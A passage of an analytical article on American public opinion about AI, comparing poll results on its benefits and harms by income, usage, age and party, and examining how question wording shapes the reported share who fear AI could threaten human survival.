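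High-income Americans have mixed views of AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, three-quarters of them were at least somewhat concerned about it, almost the same share as among the poorest. They were far more hopeful about health care, where 66% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 34% of people in households with incomes under $50,000. On education, 62% of both groups expected more harm than good.

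### Knowledge and use

People who say they know more about AI are less negative about its effect on their daily lives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 40% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Even among those who said they knew a great deal, 54% expected more harm. This group was also the most likely to think that the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests, at 64%, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

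Annenberg's results show a similar trend across levels of AI use. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, light users at most a few times, and non-users never.

| Group | Positive for the US (%) | Negative for the US (%) | Positive for medical research (%) | Negative for jobs (%) | Negative for privacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 29 | 29 | 72 | 57 | 69 |
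| Light users | 14 | 40 | 52 | 59 | 69 |
| Non-users | 9 | 54 | 31 | 58 | 68 |

The figures for medical research come from the spring survey and the rest from the summer survey. Heavy users expect more benefits from AI, but they are just as worried about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. They are evenly split on whether AI's effect on the country overall is positive or negative, with a margin of error of about ±9 points on the gap between the two views.

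As with Quinnipiac's 2025 figures on use, the gap doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, since people who already like AI may use it more. Something else could also cause both. For example, a well-paid office worker may use AI because an employer provides it and think well of it because the job is going well. Age doesn't explain the difference, because non-users are more often over 65, the least negative age group in Annenberg's survey.

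Annenberg's two surveys show how comparing such groups over time can mislead. Between spring and summer, the net score of heavy users rose from −11 to 0, while that of non-users fell from −35 to −45. Both changes are within their margins of error. Even if they were real, they would not show that use had improved anyone's opinion, because people had moved between the groups. The share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%.

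The gap in views between users and non-users of AI can widen without anyone changing their mind. In a group of 40 heavy users, for example, 12 might be positive about AI and 16 negative. If four of the negative users stop using it, the remaining 36 are evenly split, with 12 positive and 12 negative, and the non-users include four more critics.

Annenberg could compare the people who started using AI between its two surveys with those who still didn't use it, but it hasn't reported whether use and opinion changed together. Even if they did, people might have started using AI because their opinion of it had already improved.

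Pew's figures by age allow a rougher check of whether using AI makes people less worried. If it does, concern should have fallen most, or risen least, in the age groups where use grew most.

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 (%) | Use chatbots, 2026 (%) | More concerned, 2024 (%) | More concerned, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 39 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 47 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 56 | 47 |
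| 65 and over | 12 | 23 | 59 | 59 |

Changes in use and concern show no clear relationship across the four age groups, which gives little support to the idea that familiarity alone makes people less concerned about AI. Use grew by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest, but concern rose by 16 points in one of these groups and stayed level in the other. Among people aged 30 to 49, who had the largest rise in use, concern rose slightly. It fell considerably in the group with the second-largest rise. However, four groups are too few to rule out an effect, and Pew changed its chatbot question between the two years.

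The share of women who use chatbots rose from 28% to 47% in two years, close to men's 50%, but women remain much more negative about AI. However, fewer women use chatbots every day (20%, compared with 27% of men). Experience with chatbots can also be disappointing. Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of adults under 30 said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it, compared with 10% and 2% of people over 65.

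An experiment could separate the effect of using AI on people's opinions from their reasons for using it. Researchers could offer a random half of non-users free access, training and a reason to use AI, then compare the opinions of both halves some months later. Many of those who dislike AI most would probably decline, so the result would mainly describe people who were already willing to try it.

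## Are Americans worried that AI could threaten human survival?

Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about a quarter to a third consider human extinction likely or see a high risk of it. Roser cites a September 2026 poll in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% "believe there is a risk".

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Another 14% were not so concerned, 11% were not concerned at all and 2% gave no opinion. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). If weighting reduced precision as much as in Quinnipiac's March poll,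 the margin of error is about ±3.6 points, so chance can't explain a majority this large.

### From concern to belief

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about a possibility, not how likely they thought it was. The words "could potentially" cover anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. As with the risks in Ipsos's survey, concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, so someone who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

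When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. The age groups differed less in how likely they thought it was, so older people's lower concern can't be due only to thinking extinction is less likely.

Some of the 73% may also reflect general unease about AI. The 38% who were very concerned about human survival in September match the share who were very concerned about AI as a whole in March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). That is surprising, because concern about AI as a whole can also come from jobs, privacy, schools and other issues. People who dislike AI for any of these reasons may have expressed that dislike when answering the survival question. But the two polls were six months apart, and prominent warnings about AI in September may have made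 people worry more about survival in particular.

On the other hand, someone who sees no risk has little reason to be concerned, and even some of the 25% who were not concerned may think there is a small risk. A poll that directly asked about risk supports Roser. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate.

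Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, gives the remaining answers in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, which adds up to the 22% reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). So 78% of adults saw at least some risk, and about 15% didn't know.

Roser's statement is therefore correct if "a risk" means any risk, however small. But many readers will take it to mean a serious risk, and the Quinnipiac question can't show how many people believe the risk is serious. "73% are concerned" would be safer. Landymore's title goes even further beyond the survey data, since Public First asked people to rate a risk, not to say whether it terrified them.

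Some of the 73% may be worried about how people will use AI, for example that a government or terrorist group might use it to build a weapon. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

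### How the share depends on the question

In Ipsos's October survey, 33% of adults saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table orders these and other results by the share of people who gave each answer.

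| Answer | Poll | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a small risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 78 |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 63 |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43 |
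| Very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38 |
| At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 37 |
| A high risk of human extinction | Ipsos, October 2026 | 33 |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27 |
| Almost certain that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 17 |
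| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 16 |

The effect of the threshold is clearest in the four Public First results, because they come from the same people answering the same question. A writer could report that 78%, 63%, 37% or 17% of Americans think AI might destroy humanity, depending on which answers the writer counts. The results from Ipsos and The Argument are fairly close to the 37% who saw at least a significant risk, even though the three polls were worded differently and The Argument's covered only registered voters.

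The 17% is harder to interpret because it seems high next to the 27% who merely thought extinction likely. Some people may have meant that they were almost certain a risk exists, rather than that AI will destroy humanity. Careless answers may also have added a few points, as they can with any rare opinion in an online poll.

None of these questions asked for a percentage chance, so each person had to decide what "moderate", "high" or "likely" meant. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call the risk small, because humanity would probably survive, or high, because a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is enormous. Asking for a number and specifying a period, such as the next 50 years, would remove that ambiguity. But people find small probabilities hard to estimate, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

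Views on pausing AI also suggest that many people take the possibility of a disaster seriously without thinking it likely. In the Public First poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. In the same poll, 37% saw at least a significant risk to humanity, so at least 11% of adults wanted a pause without seeing a risk that large. Some of them may have been thinking of other risks.

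### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

The 6-point rise in 2025 is about as large as its margin of error, so it may partly be due to chance. But the pattern resembles the one in Gallup's surveys, where views of AI improved after 2023 and later returned to their starting point. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, a higher share than among others.

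A later YouGov survey asked about "a technology", rather than AI specifically, ending the human race, and found 41% concerned and 45% not concerned. These results were similar to those for AI, although one might expect more people to be concerned about technology in general, since it includes nuclear weapons. This may mean that people react to the idea of extinction without thinking much about the cause, but opinion may also have changed between the surveys.

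Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points above YouGov's latest figure for AI. Both pollsters asked about concern, but Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than YouGov's "will cause the end", because humanity might overcome a threat to its survival. The samples also differ, since YouGov recruits volunteers online and Quinnipiac telephones people at random.

The polls' dates probably also matter. YouGov's figure is from June 2025, while Quinnipiac polled people shortly after a series of public warnings. In September 2026, a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", Landymore reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% saw the warnings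 as marketing, according to The Express Tribune.

It is impossible to say how much the warnings raised concern without a poll that used the same wording before and after September, but many Americans were already worried. A telephone poll by Monmouth University in January 2023 found 55% worried about an existential threat from AI and 44% not worried, according to a list of surveys compiled by the research group AI Impacts. An earlier Quinnipiac poll asked people to choose between two sides, and 54% thought AI would threaten humanity while 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*.

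### Democrats and Republicans

Fear of extinction is common in both parties, though more so among Democrats. In the Public First poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. In Ipsos's survey, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, according to ABC News.

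Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". This may have made some Republicans less willing to say the risk is high, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded most Trump voters that there is nothing to worry about.

### How much weight voters give to AI

Few voters treat AI as a priority, even if they think it could end humanity. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, according to Jain.

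These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue (27% minus 25%). So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4% of voters divided by 73%). Rounding makes both percentages uncertain, but people who expected AI to cause extinction were apparently little more likely than others to make it a priority.

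They may still care about AI, contrary to the title of Jain's article. A person can have more than two serious concerns, and someone struggling to pay the rent may put the cost of living and health care first. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

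Americans also favor caution when a question presents a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Ranking issues is a harder test of concern than choosing safety over speed or innovation, because putting AI near the top means leaving something else out.

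Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that it may take a crisis to make AI more important to voters.

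Voters may also see no way to act on their concern in an election. In Ipsos's October survey, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. If both parties seem equally unlikely to prevent a disaster, even someone terrified of AI has little reason to choose a candidate on that basis. AI could then become more important to voters without a crisis if one party convinced them it had a better plan.

Another possible explanation for the polls is that many people don't firmly believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. Calling it likely has no consequences for respondents, and someone who had never considered the question might answer differently a week later. People who expected AI to kill everyone within a few years would surely rank it among their top issues. But the question, as Jain reports it, set no time limit, so a voter who expects extinction in 200 years can sincerely call it likely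 and still care more about next month's bills.

The November 2026 midterm elections gave some evidence of how voters act on their concerns about AI. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. But economic issues were more important and did the most visible damage to Trump's party (CBS News, 2026).

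The exit polls fit Jain's view that people respond to effects they can see, since a data center is a large building that may raise local electricity bills. They do not measure how much human survival mattered to voters. The 6% from June is not directly comparable with the exit polls, because voters could call several things a major factor but could name only two top issues. Most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican, so even this concrete concern seldom changed their vote.
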